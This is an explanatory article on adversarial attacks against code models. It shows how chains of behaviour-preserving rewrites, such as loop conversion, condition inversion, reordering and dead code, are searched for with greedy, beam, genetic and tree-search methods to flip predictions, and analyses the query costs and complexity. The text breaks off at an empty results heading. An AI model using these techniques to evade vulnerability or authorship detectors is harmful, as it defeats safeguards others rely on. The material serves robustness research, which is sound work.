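# Searching for chains of structural rewrites that fool code models

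## Code models, program rewrites and what counts as fooling a model

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes program code as input and labels, compares, summarises or writes code. The same computation can be written in many ways. For example, a loop can use `for` or `while`, and two independent statements can appear in either order. A dependable code model would give the same answer for every version, but many do not. Since 2019, researchers have built attacks that exploit this weakness by rewriting a program, without changing what it does, until the model's answer changes.

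The simplest attacks only rename variables. Others change statements and control flow, apply several such changes in a row, and use a search procedure to find a combination that fools the model. It is unclear how quickly the search effort grows as these combinations get longer, or whether structural changes expose failures that renaming would miss.

### The tasks, and what an error means in each

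In clone detection, the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In function classification, it assigns a program to a category, such as the programming exercise the program solves. Method-name prediction means supplying a function's name from its body. Code summarisation means describing code in ordinary language, and vulnerability detection means deciding whether code contains a security hole. Authorship attribution means identifying the programmer from the style of the code, and it is relevant here because an early search-based attack targeted it.

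Very small changes to a program can make a code model err. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, tested code2vec, a neural network that predicts method names, on a Java function that sorts an array. It predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97%. When they instead kept the names and declared one unused variable, `upperhexdigits`, it predicted `escape` with 100%. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, changed a prediction by a related model, code2seq, from `indexOfTarget` to `search` by adding logging statements. Both models are small by present standards.

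*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for a rewritten program to count as a success. The model must handle the original correctly and the rewritten version wrongly, the rewritten version must be syntactically valid, and both must produce the same results from the same input. The last condition is the hard one to guarantee, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent.

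The first condition is easy to check for fixed labels but harder to check for summaries, because many different sentences can describe the same function correctly. Du and colleagues compare the model's summary with a reference summary using BLEU-4, a score based on the four-word sequences the two share, and count an attack as successful when the score is zero. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold and excludes any program whose summary scored zero before the attack. The test is crude, because a summary can share no four-word sequence with the reference and still be correct.

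A predicted method name can earn partial credit. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) splits each name into its parts, so `result_compute` counts as an exact match for `computeResult`. The answer `compute` has perfect precision because its only part is right, but a recall of one half because it contains one of the two parts wanted. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. A fall in F1 is therefore weaker evidence that a model was fooled than a flipped label, because the predicted names may still be partly right.

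### One function, five rewrites

A rewrite changes a program's text but is meant to keep its behaviour the same. The Java function below returns the number of scores that reach a limit minus the number that fall short.

```java
int passMargin(int[] scores, int limit) {
    int passed = 0;
    int failed = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < scores.length; i++) {
        if (scores[i] >= limit) passed++;
        else failed++;
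    }
    return passed - failed;
}
```

Some models read a program as a sequence of tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the text, such as `int`, `passed` and `=`. Others start from the syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program nest. Its inner nodes are constructs such as loops and conditionals, and its leaves are names and constants. Models like code2vec take a sample of the paths between leaves as input. A rewrite that changes one of these representations slightly can change the other drastically.

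Loop conversion turns the `for` into a `while`:

```java
    int i = 0;
    while (i < scores.length) {
        if (scores[i] >= limit) passed++;
        else failed++;
        i++;
    }
```

Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop changes the syntax tree much more than the tokens. `while` replaces `for`, and every other token survives, though `int i = 0;` moves in front of the loop and `i++` moves to the end of the body. In the tree, a node with two children (condition, body) replaces a loop node with four (start, condition, step, body), and the start and step become separate statements.

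Condition inversion negates the test and swaps the two branches:

```java
        if (scores[i] < limit) failed++;
        else passed++;
```

Here one operator changes and two names trade places, while in the tree two branches swap under the same conditional.

Two statements can be reordered only if they are independent, by which Rabin and colleagues mean that neither depends on the other for its data or for whether it runs. The declarations of `passed` and `failed` are independent. Putting `int failed = 0;` first swaps two subtrees and leaves the tree with the same nodes.

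Dead-code insertion adds a statement with no effect on the result, such as `if (false) return 0;` just before the loop. The sequence grows by seven tokens and the tree by one subtree, and the existing code keeps its order. A model that reads paths between leaves gets extra paths, some of which start or end in code that never runs.

Renaming replaces a name everywhere it occurs. Changing `passed` to `n1` alters three tokens. The tree keeps its shape, and only the text of three leaves changes.

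### Inserting and rearranging

The first four of these are structural rewrites, because they change statements or control flow and not only names. They are either inserting rewrites, which add code that doesn't affect the result, or rearranging rewrites, which re-express or reorder existing code. Loop conversion, condition inversion and reordering are rearranging rewrites.

The two kinds of rewrite differ in how many times they can be applied. A function with one loop has only one loop to convert, but an attacker can keep inserting junk code until the file can hold no more. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) penalizes its reinforcement-learning search for each piece of junk code, since nothing else limits the amount. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*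 (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) rules out junk code on the ground that normal developers would not write it.

Rewrites that insert code can also introduce words of the attacker's choosing. The unused variable that led code2vec to predict `escape` was a structural rewrite in form, but an unused variable with a more ordinary name might not have changed the prediction. So when an attack succeeds by inserting code, the new words alone may explain the success. Rewrites that rearrange code leave much less room for that doubt, because they add few new tokens and usually no new names. An experiment that pools the two kinds cannot show whether a model is sensitive to structure.

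### From a rewrite to a chain

A site is a place in a program where a given rewrite can be applied. `passMargin` has one site for loop conversion, one for condition inversion and one for reordering a pair of neighbouring statements, but six where a dead branch could be inserted. The number of sites grows quickly in longer code. Zhang and colleagues counted 45 sites for their fifteen kinds of rewrite in one short C program, 18 of them constants that the attack could replace with small sums.

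A chain is a sequence of rewrites applied one after another to the same program, and its length, k, is the number of rewrites in it. Take loop conversion first. It turns `int i = 0;` into a statement of its own, which can then change places with `int failed = 0;`. Condition inversion comes last:

```java
int passMargin(int[] scores, int limit) {
    int passed = 0;
    int i = 0;
    int failed = 0;
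    while (i < scores.length) {
        if (scores[i] < limit) failed++;
        else passed++;
        i++;
    }
    return passed - failed;
}
```

This chain has length 3. Its first rewrite created a site for the second, which had none in the original function. A search that lists all the sites at the start and chooses only from that list would therefore miss chains like this one.

Suppose the target model, the code model under attack, is a classifier that correctly labels the original function as "counting" with a score of 0.90. Loop conversion leaves the score at 0.90, and the reordering lowers it to 0.89. The inversion lowers it to 0.40, and a wrong label now scores highest. Checking the model's output on a candidate program counts as one query, so this attack used three queries, plus one to confirm that the model labeled the original correctly.

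The attacker in this invented case used only the target model's output scores. An attack that sees these scores but not the model's weights or gradients is called a score-based black-box attack. Most attacks that search for chains work under this restriction or a similar one. Some query a surrogate model, a stand-in that the search can query freely, and then try the finished program on the real target. The number of queries matters because queries take time and because, as Du and colleagues point out, a large number of them looks suspicious to whoever runs the model.

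The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model first handled correctly that it gets wrong after the attack. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 functions correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 300 of those 900, the rate is one third. The 100 functions it mislabeled from the start are excluded. Rabin and colleagues instead report the percentage of rewritten programs on which the prediction changes. This can't substitute for an attack success rate because it also counts wrong answers that change to other wrong answers or to right ones.

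### The search problem

Let x be a program with the correct label y, let f be the target model, with f(x) = y, and let 𝒯 be the set of available rewrites, each applied at a definite site. The task is to find a short chain t₁, t₂, …, tₖ from 𝒯 such that

f(tₖ(… t₂(t₁(x)) …)) ≠ y.

This is the untargeted form of the problem that Quiring and colleagues study. In the targeted form, the new label must be one the attacker chooses, which in their setting means the model must attribute the code to a chosen other programmer. They look for short chains because a lightly edited program is less likely to arouse suspicion. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead fix the chain length k and look for the chain that maximises the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. In both cases, the number of candidate chains grows exponentially with k.

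Attacks on image classifiers use gradients to avoid blind search. A gradient shows which way to nudge each number in the input to increase the model's error, and pixel values can be changed by small amounts. Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop can't be done partially, so an attack on a code model can't follow the gradient in small steps in the same way.

For names there is a way round. Yefet and colleagues represent a variable name as a long row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. They compute the gradient with respect to that row, and take the name at the position where the gradient points most strongly. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, extend the idea to the choice of sites. They give each site a switch, 0 or 1, and allow at most k switches to be on. During the optimisation the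 switches may take values in between, so that gradients can act on them, and a random draw turns the result back into definite choices. But their rewrites are renamings and inserted print statements, and both come down to choosing a token for a slot. (They sort their rewrites into "replace" and "insert", which resembles the division into rearranging and inserting; their "replace" examples, however, are all renamings.)

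Loop conversion has no such slot to fill. It removes a node, builds another and moves two fragments, and the gradient with respect to the old tokens carries no information about a program structured differently. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore enumerate the sequences of rewrites, leave holes wherever a rewrite needs a name or a string, and use gradients only to fill the holes. Quiring and colleagues face a further obstacle because the attribution methods they attack first convert code into a list of numerical features. Even an attacker who knew which features would fool the classifier would have no general way to turn them back into a program, and a program with those features may not exist.

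All of this requires access to gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. An obvious alternative is hill climbing, which tries each possible rewrite on its own, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats. Quiring and colleagues reject it because a single rewrite often does not change the score. In the invented example, neither of the first two steps would have appeared to help.

### How often researchers use each rewrite

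Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 studies from 2019 to September 2024 that test code models with behaviour-preserving rewrites. Metamorphic testing checks whether related inputs get suitably related outputs, without needing to know the right output in advance. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead-code insertion in 64.5% and control-flow rewrites in 58%.

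The percentages count studies (39, 29 and 26 of the 45), and many studies fall under more than one heading. A study that tried dead code once counts as much as a study devoted to it. The percentages therefore show which rewrites researchers use, but not which ones fool models most often. The 58% for control flow also doesn't measure how many studies rearrange code, because that category includes rewrites such as wrapping code in `if(true)`, while statement reordering appears under four headings.

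*Auto-SPT* (2025) gives a narrower tally in a table of eleven earlier studies. Ten use renaming, five invert conditions, three convert between `for` and `while` loops, and three swap statements. The studies are a selection, not a systematic sample, but the counts suggest that individual rearranging rewrites are much rarer than one might infer from the 58%.

Studies rarely search for chains of rewrites. Asgari and colleagues found that studies most often apply rewrites in a single pass, at random or by fixed rules, with no feedback from the model. They suggest that future work examine how several rewrites interact, because chains may expose weaknesses that single-step tests miss. The most frequent target was CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code and English text, which appears in 15 of the 45 studies. GPT-type models appear in five.

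## Theory: how the number of chains grows and how hard the search is

An attacker who can choose among |𝒯| rewrites at every step can build |𝒯|ᵏ chains of length k. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used eight rewrites in 2020, which gives 64 chains of length 2 and 32,768 of length 5. Each of their test sets held 20,000 programs, so trying every chain of length 5 on one test set would have taken about 655 million queries. Instead, they drew ten chains at random, 0.03% of the total, and for each program kept the one that raised the model's loss most.

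Larger sets of rewrites produce many more possible chains. The reinforcement-learning search by Zhang and colleagues chooses among 15 kinds of rewrite at each step, which gives 759,375 chains of length 5. At the same length, *Auto-SPT* has up to 3.2 million chains because it uses sets of up to 20 rewrites, and the tree search by Quiring and colleagues has up to about 60 million because it has up to 36 options at each step.

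Even these figures are too low, because they count kinds of rewrite and ignore the choices within each kind. Renaming offers the most choices. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the n parameters of a function can be renamed in roughly Vⁿ ways, where V is the size of the model's vocabulary. Their models had an input vocabulary of 15,000 entries, so the two parameters of `passMargin` alone allow about 225 million renamings.

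### Counting by site

Zhang and colleagues count sites instead. They encode a program as a row of bits, one for each site, where 1 means the rewrite is applied and 0 means it isn't. The 45 sites in their C program are 18 constants, five names, five blocks that can take junk code, four `for` loops, four comparisons, four increments, two definitions, two groups of statements that can change places, and one compound assignment. The bits have 2⁴⁵ possible settings, about 3.5 × 10¹³. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 1,100 years.

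Limiting the length of a chain makes the search much shorter. There are 1,221,759 ways to choose five sites out of 45, and the same attacker could test them all in about 20 minutes. If the order of the five rewrites matters, there are 5! = 120 times as many chains, or 45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41 = 146,611,080, and testing them takes nearly 41 hours.

When each site can be used only once, the number of ways to choose k of 45 sites peaks at about 4.1 × 10¹² when k is 22 or 23, then falls to one when all 45 are rewritten. The encoding also caps junk code by giving each block a single bit.

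With this encoding, Zhang and colleagues' random search strategy sets each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it applies 22.5 rewrites to this program on average. The chance that it applies five or fewer is about one in 25 million, so an attacker who wants a lightly edited program has to limit the number of 1s explicitly.

A bit records only whether to rewrite a site, not how. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for attacks on ordinary text that swap words for synonyms. A text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions. With 45 sites and one substitute per site, that is 2⁴⁵ − 1. But Zhang and colleagues' formal rule for constants replaces a number with a difference, and the number subtracted can be any whole number from 10 to 1,000. Each constant therefore has 991 possible rewrites, and the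 18 constants alone produce about 10⁵⁴ programs.

Most of those programs differ only in their arithmetic, so a model is unlikely to treat each one differently. *Auto-SPT* (2025) gives some evidence that a larger set of chains need not make a stronger attack. It defines the diameter of a set of rewrites as the largest distance that a clone detector assigns to any two programs reachable from the same original in k steps. The diversity of the set is its diameter divided by the average diameter after removing one rewrite, so a value near 1 means that removing a rewrite barely changes the diameter on average. The experiment started with four rewrites (renaming, loop conversion and two changes to conditionals) and added more implementations of each, with CodeBERT as the target model. Going from 12 implementations to 16 barely strengthened the attack, although it raised the number of five-step chains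 from 248,832 to 1,048,576. The results are estimates from a search limited to five steps, because measuring the diameter exactly would require trying every chain.

### When the order of rewrites matters

Two rewrites commute if applying them in either order gives the same program. Rewrites at separate sites usually do. In `passMargin`, condition inversion changes only the `if` statement, and swapping the declarations changes only the first two lines of the body. Whichever comes first, the result is:

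```java
    int failed = 0;
    int passed = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < scores.length; i++) {
        if (scores[i] < limit) failed++;
        else passed++;
    }
```

If all five rewrites in a chain commute, its 120 possible orders produce the same program, so testing them takes only one query. A search can avoid repeat queries by recording the programs it has already tested.

Order starts to matter when one rewrite creates or removes a site for another, as in the three-step chain for `passMargin`. Zhang and colleagues' set includes a rewrite from `for` to `while` and another from `while` to `for`. Their C program contains this loop, and the two lines below it show what happens when the rewrites follow each other:

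```c
for (i = 0; i < 6; i++) { b[i] = 0; }

i = 0; while (i < 6) { b[i] = 0; i++; }

i = 0; for (; i < 6;) { b[i] = 0; i++; }
```

The last version is a `for` loop again, but it differs from the original because the start and the step remain outside the loop's header. The two rewrites can't be applied in the opposite order, since the original program has no `while` loop. For the same reason, the 45-bit encoding has no bit for the second rewrite, so none of its 2⁴⁵ settings produces this program. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors that read code as a graph, includes this pair of rewrites among its worked examples.

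Inserted code can also be rewritten in its turn. One of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' rewrites adds a dead branch, and another replaces a Boolean constant with an equivalent comparison of strings. `passMargin` contains no Boolean constant, so the second rewrite has no site until the first has supplied one:

```java
if (false) { int spare = 0; }

if ("a" != "a") { int spare = 0; }
```

The new variable `spare` is also a site for renaming, so each insertion adds options for the next step. A formula with a fixed number of sites therefore gives too low a count of chains.

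Even two rewrites of the same kind can fail to commute if their sites overlap. After loop conversion, `passMargin` begins by declaring three independent variables in the order `passed`, `failed`, `i`. Swapping the first two lines and then the last two gives `failed`, `i`, `passed`, while making the same swaps in the reverse order gives `i`, `passed`, `failed`.

All of this concerns the program text. Even if two rewrites commute, their effects on the model may not be independent, and together they can have an effect that neither has alone.

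### What each search method costs

Suppose a program has n sites, each with one possible rewrite that can be used once, and the attacker wants a chain of k rewrites whose order doesn't matter. The formulas below give the number of queries a search makes if it doesn't succeed early, excluding the one query on the original program.

Exhaustive search tests every choice of k sites, which takes C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) queries.

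Greedy search, or hill climbing, adds the best single rewrite at each step. It has n options at the first step, n − 1 at the second, and so on, so for 45 sites and k = 5 it needs at most 45 + 44 + 43 + 42 + 41 = 215 queries. A variant that needs fewer queries ranks the rewrites by their separate effects, which takes n queries, and then adds them in that order without testing the alternatives again. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) uses "greedy search" more loosely, to mean drawing sequences of modifications at random, either for a set number of steps or until one changes the prediction.

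Beam search keeps the b best programs at each step. Greedy search is the special case b = 1. The first step still takes only n queries, because the search starts from a single program, and each later step takes up to b times as many queries as a greedy step.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of p candidates, here rows of bits, and produces each new generation by combining and altering the better ones. Testing every member of the initial population and of g further generations takes p(g + 1) queries. Yoo and colleagues used a population of 60 and at most 20 generations.

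Monte Carlo tree search builds the chain one move at a time. Before each move it runs N iterations, and each iteration picks a partly built chain, tries continuations and passes their scores back up the tree. If an iteration makes q queries, building a chain of k moves takes kNq queries.

| Search | Queries at most | 45 sites, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive, order ignored | C(n, k) | 1,221,759 |
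| Exhaustive, every order | n! / (n − k)! | 146,611,080 |
| Greedy | kn − k(k − 1)/2 | 215 |
| Ranked greedy | n + k − 1 | 49 |
| Beam, b = 5 | n + b[(k − 1)n − k(k − 1)/2] | 895 |
| Genetic, p = 60, g = 20 | p(g + 1) | 1,260 |
| Tree search, N = 100, q = 10 | kNq | 5,000 |

The values of N and q are only for illustration. Unlike the other rows, the last two give budgets that the attacker sets in advance, so neither formula contains the number of sites, and the genetic one doesn't contain k either. Adding sites leaves both budgets unchanged, and lengthening chains leaves the genetic one unchanged, but either change affects the chance that the budget is enough.

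Doubling the chain length to ten raises the number of queries from 215 to 405 for greedy search and from 1.2 million to 3.2 billion for exhaustive search. If greedy search may continue until it has used every site, it needs n(n + 1)/2 queries, which grows with the square of the number of sites, n, and comes to 1,035 for the C program. Yoo and colleagues observed this quadratic growth in their experiments on text.

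The beam search in *Auto-SPT* can apply each kind of rewrite repeatedly, so its list of options doesn't shrink. With 20 kinds of rewrite, a beam of five and ten steps, it makes at most 20 + 9 × 5 × 20 = 920 queries per program, compared with 20¹⁰ (about 10¹³) possible chains. It may need fewer queries because it discards candidates that are invalid or fail their unit tests before ranking the rest.

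Searching for a chain involves establishing that each rewrite is safe, as well as querying the model. In 2019, Yefet and colleagues used only renaming and dead code because reordering statements safely requires a deeper analysis of the program.

In text, an attacker loses only a little by using a search that makes fewer queries. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT language model trained to classify Yelp reviews. With one of their three sources of substitute words, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews and took 810 queries on average, while beam search with a width of eight succeeded on 42.7% and took 5,546. But swapping words is an unusually simple problem. Their searches changed each word at most once, and a swap never creates a new word to swap, so the order of the changes didn't affect the final text. With structural rewrites, the order may affect the final code.

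### When greedy search works

Greedy search finds the best chain if effects add up, meaning that each rewrite lowers the score by a fixed amount whatever else is in the chain. The best chain of five then consists of the five rewrites with the largest separate effects. An attacker can find it in 46 queries by testing each of the 45 rewrites alone and then applying the top five together. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives the same limit, n + 1, for finding the best of all 2ⁿ settings of such a function.

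A weaker condition still gives a guarantee. Let f(S) be the largest drop in the score that an attacker can get by using only sites in the set S. The function is submodular if returns diminish, so that a rewrite adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set containing it. In symbols, whenever X ⊆ Y and s is a site outside Y,

f(X ∪ {s}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {s}) − f(Y).

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) use this property in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* to show that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible reduction in the score. This doesn't guarantee that the label changes. If the best chain would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.40, greedy search is guaranteed to lower it to about 0.58 or less, but with two labels, a score of 0.58 leaves the model's answer unchanged.

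Lei and colleagues proved that returns diminish for two simplified text classifiers: a convolutional network without some of its usual parts, and a recurrent network with one-dimensional hidden units. CodeBERT is neither of these, so the proof doesn't cover it. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, found a looser pattern in large language models, where two rewrites that each lower the model's confidence tend to lower it further when combined. This is encouraging for a greedy attacker, but it doesn't cover rewrites that have no effect on their own.

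Such rewrites are easy to construct. Imagine a classifier that has learned two signs of a counting function, the keyword `for` and the operator `>=`. It gives "counting" a score of 0.90 if the code contains either sign and 0.40 if it contains neither. Applied to `passMargin`, it behaves as follows:

| Rewrites applied | `for` present | `>=` present | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
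| Loop conversion | No | Yes | 0.90 |
| Condition inversion | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| Both | No | No | 0.40 |

Each rewrite alone removes only one sign, and the remaining sign keeps the score up. The two rewrites commute, so their order does not explain the effect. Returns increase here because inversion gains nothing alone but gains 0.50 after loop conversion.

A greedy search that requires an improvement at every step stops at the first one. A search that breaks ties at random and continues may find the pair by chance. In a program with 45 sites where only this pair matters, it succeeds within five steps if one of its first four picks belongs to the pair, because the next step then tests the other site. The chance of that is about 17%. Testing all 990 pairs is certain to work.

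Ramakrishnan and colleagues found something like this in a real model, seq2seq, which reads code as a sequence of tokens. Unrolling a `while` loop by one step had no effect on the model's F1 by itself, but it made other rewrites more damaging when combined with them. A greedy search would not have favored unrolling as the first rewrite.

The number of queries a search needs depends mainly on how many rewrites have to act together, which may be much smaller than k. With 45 sites there are 990 pairs to test, 14,190 triples and 148,995 groups of four. A greedy attacker needs at most 405 queries to find a chain of ten rewrites that each help a little. Finding a chain of five that has no effect until all five are in place can take 1,221,759. Doerr's survey covers jump functions, a family of test functions that isolate this difficulty by giving no information close to the best solution. If the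 last m incorrect bits in a string of n bits must change at once, a simple evolutionary algorithm that flips bits at random needs on the order of nᵐ evaluations.

### The PSPACE-hardness proof

Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2020 that the general problem of finding the chain of k rewrites that maximises a model's loss is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe it is larger.

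The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, deciding whether there is a string that m given deterministic finite automata all accept. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, moving to a new state after each letter, and accepts the string if it ends in one of its accepting states. The proof takes four steps to turn any instance of this problem into an attack on a code model.

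1. Write a program with m variables, and assign to each variable the initial state of one automaton.
2. Define a rewrite that takes a letter as its parameter. It replaces the state in each assignment with the state that the automaton would move to on reading that letter. Add a second rewrite that changes nothing, so that a chain of length k can also stand for a shorter string.
3. Define the model's loss as 1 if every variable holds an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.
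4. Set k = nᵐ, where n is the number of states in the largest automaton. The machines together have at most nᵐ combinations of states, and a shortest accepted string never needs to visit the same combination twice, so no longer string is needed.

In this construction, a chain of rewrites represents a string, and some chain achieves a loss of 1 exactly when the automata accept a common string. A method that always finds the best chain could therefore determine whether the automata accept a common string.

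For example, suppose one automaton cycles through states 0 and 1 and accepts in state 1, while another cycles through 0, 1 and 2 and accepts in state 2, both over a one-letter alphabet. The program starts as `v1 = 0; v2 = 0;`, and successive rewrites change the two values to (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). The loss is 0 after each of the first four rewrites and 1 after the fifth, so nothing before the fifth shows that the search is getting closer.

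The theorem is correct but has little bearing on the attacks people run. Its rewrite is artificial. It changes the values a program assigns, which preserves behaviour only if nothing later uses those variables, and no one would list it alongside loop conversion and dead code. The loss function is also built for the proof. Most importantly, the chains are exponentially long. Ten automata with ten states each give k = 10¹⁰, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments stopped at k = 5.

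Chain length accounts for much of the difficulty. According to *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Fernau, Hoffmann and Wehar, 2021), the automata problem is PSPACE-complete if the limit on the string's length is written in binary, where a few digits can represent a very large number. It is only NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, with one mark for each symbol allowed. Similarly, the problem for code is in NP if the chain is short enough to write out and the program stays a manageable size, because a computer can then check the chain by applying it and running the model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues contrast their result with image classifiers, for which finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, but this contrast largely disappears for chains of realistic length.

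The extra difficulty also disappears when the rewrites commute. Fernau and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, even with no limit on length, for automata in which the order of the letters does not matter. The one-letter example above is of this kind.

NP-complete problems are still hard in the worst case, and Lei and colleagues proved that choosing up to m replacements in a text is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers. For a fixed k, the search is easier in theory because the number of chains is polynomial in the number of options, such as n⁵. The automata problem probably has no faster algorithm in which the power of n doesn't grow with k, such as one with a running time of 2ᵏ × n². According to Fernau and colleagues' summary of known results, the problem with string length as the parameter belongs to a class for which researchers don't expect such algorithms to exist.

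### Searching with no assumptions about the model

Hardness proofs concern the number of computing steps, but an attacker may care more about the number of queries. A problem can be NP-hard and still need few queries. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, a standard NP-hard problem. An algorithm that can learn about the network only through queries needs at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 of them for n points. It queries each possible connection and then computes the answer, which may take exponential time.

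The reverse also happens, and it is worse for a black-box attacker. Suppose the available chains produce M different programs, and the target model mislabels exactly one of them. It labels all the others correctly, each with a score of 0.90. A failed query then rules out one program and gives no hint about the rest. The attacker needs M queries at worst and (M + 1)/2 on average, and Doerr's survey includes a proof that no strategy can improve on that average, even one that uses randomness or adapts to earlier answers.

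If every chain gives a different program, M is |𝒯|ᵏ. With eight rewrites and k = 5, the search takes 32,768 queries at worst and about 16,384 on average. For the C program with 45 sites and no limit on length, the average is 2⁴⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹³. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and ant-colony methods all need exponential time on this problem. The bound also covers tree search and reinforcement learning, because it applies to any method that learns only from queries. An attacker who doesn't know whether the model makes any error at all has to test all M programs to rule one out. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, unless it covered most of the space or there is reason to think the scores would have guided it to an error.

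An attacker who sees only labels is closer to this worst case, because the model returns the same label for every program that fails to fool it. Seeing the model's scores helps only to the extent that they change before the label does.

Real models presumably make more than one error in 32,768. If w of the M programs fool the model, testing them in random order takes (M + 1)/(w + 1) queries on average to find one. When 1% succeed, that is about 100 queries, whether there are 32,768 candidates or 1,221,759. The number of queries depends on the share of chains that work, and hardly at all on how many chains there are. If that share rises with k, successful chains are easier to find at longer lengths, even though there are far more chains to search. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results suggest this is true for small models, since ten random chains of length 5 did more damage than the best single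 rewrite when gradients chose the names and strings in both.

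## Attack demonstrations using Monte Carlo tree search

Ten random chains can badly degrade a small model's performance, but drawing chains this way makes no use of the scores from earlier queries. Monte Carlo tree search also draws chains at random, but it records every score and uses more of its queries to extend the chains that have scored well. The game-playing program AlphaGo made the method well known. In 2019, Quiring and colleagues applied it to program rewriting by treating the attack as a game against the classifier. They attacked two models that identify the author of a C++ program.

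### How the 2019 search works

Each node of the tree is a version of the program, each edge is a rewrite, and the root is the original program. The search repeats four steps N times.

1. Selection: starting at the root, it goes down from parent to child until it reaches a node that it has not selected before or one that has no children.
2. Simulation: from that node it draws a batch of different random chains, each with at most five rewrites, and queries the target model on the program at the end of each chain.
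3. Expansion: it adds the chains to the tree. Chains that begin with the same rewrite share a node.
4. Backpropagation: it passes each score back up from the end of the chain to the root. Every node on the way adds one to its visit count and stores the score.

The root's child with the highest average score then becomes the new root. This move commits the attack to one rewrite, and the four steps repeat from there. The attack stops when it succeeds, reaches a fixed number of moves, or makes several moves without improvement.

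Many versions of tree search select a child with a formula called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees. It picks the child with the highest value of

x̄ + c√(ln V / v),

where x̄ is the child's average score, v is its number of visits, V is its parent's number of visits and c is a constant. The second term is large for children with few visits. Quiring and colleagues approximate this formula with three simple rules that take turns from one iteration to the next: choose the child with the highest average score, the fewest visits, or the highest standard deviation. The last rule favours a rewrite whose continuations range from useless to very good.

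A classifier can score any program, so a simulated chain can stop after one or two rewrites, whereas a simulated game of Go has to reach the end to determine the winner. Each simulated chain uses one query, whatever its length. The finished attack may have more than five rewrites because the limit of five applies only to each simulated chain. A chain can start several levels below the root, and every move of the root adds another rewrite.

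Each branch in the search tree is a kind of rewrite, and each node has up to 36 branches. When a rewrite could apply at several sites, a pseudo-random seed determines which one is used, so the search doesn't compare sites.

Quiring and colleagues don't report N, the number of chains in a batch or the maximum number of moves, and neither does the readme file of *Source Code Imitator*, their public code. The formula kNq therefore can't be calculated for the best-known attack that uses tree search. The study also reports no query counts, so it doesn't show how the number of queries grows with chain length.

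### One round on a small tree

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose `passMargin` has four available rewrites: loop conversion (L), condition inversion (I), swapping the first two declarations (S) and inserting a dead branch (D). The target model initially gives a wrong label a score of 0.10, and the attack succeeds if that score exceeds 0.50. S always adds 0.02. Applying both L and I adds 0.35, but either one alone adds nothing. D adds nothing. The search draws three chains in each iteration, and N is 3.

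| Iteration | Selection rule | Starting node | Chains drawn, with the score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | Original program | S (0.12); L, I (0.45); L, S (0.12) |
| 2 | Fewest visits | S | L (0.12); I (0.12); I, D (0.12) |
| 3 | Highest standard deviation | L | D (0.10); S, I (0.47); D, S (0.12) |

After the first iteration, L has two visits because two chains pass through it, and S has one. The second iteration therefore starts from S. All four scores under S are now 0.12, while those under L are 0.45 and 0.12, so the rule for the third iteration selects L. At the end of the round, the five scores under L average 0.252 and the four under S average 0.12, so the root moves to L.

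The search used nine queries to choose a rewrite that has no effect on its own. It never queried the program with L alone, because it evaluated L using the scores of programs further down the tree. Hill climbing would have tested the four rewrites separately and chosen S, the only one that raises the score. Adding any of the other three to S does not raise the score further, so a version of hill climbing that requires an improvement at every step would have stopped at 0.12 after seven queries.

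The draw in this example was lucky. If there were 36 rewrites to choose from, only about one in 36 next steps after L would be I. L's average over all next steps would then be about 0.11, below the 0.12 for S. Once a chain happens to combine L and I, the standard-deviation rule directs more queries to L. But the final choice of move depends on the average, which can hide a rare good continuation. Here a wrong first move would do little harm, since L and I still work after S.

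### Results against two author classifiers

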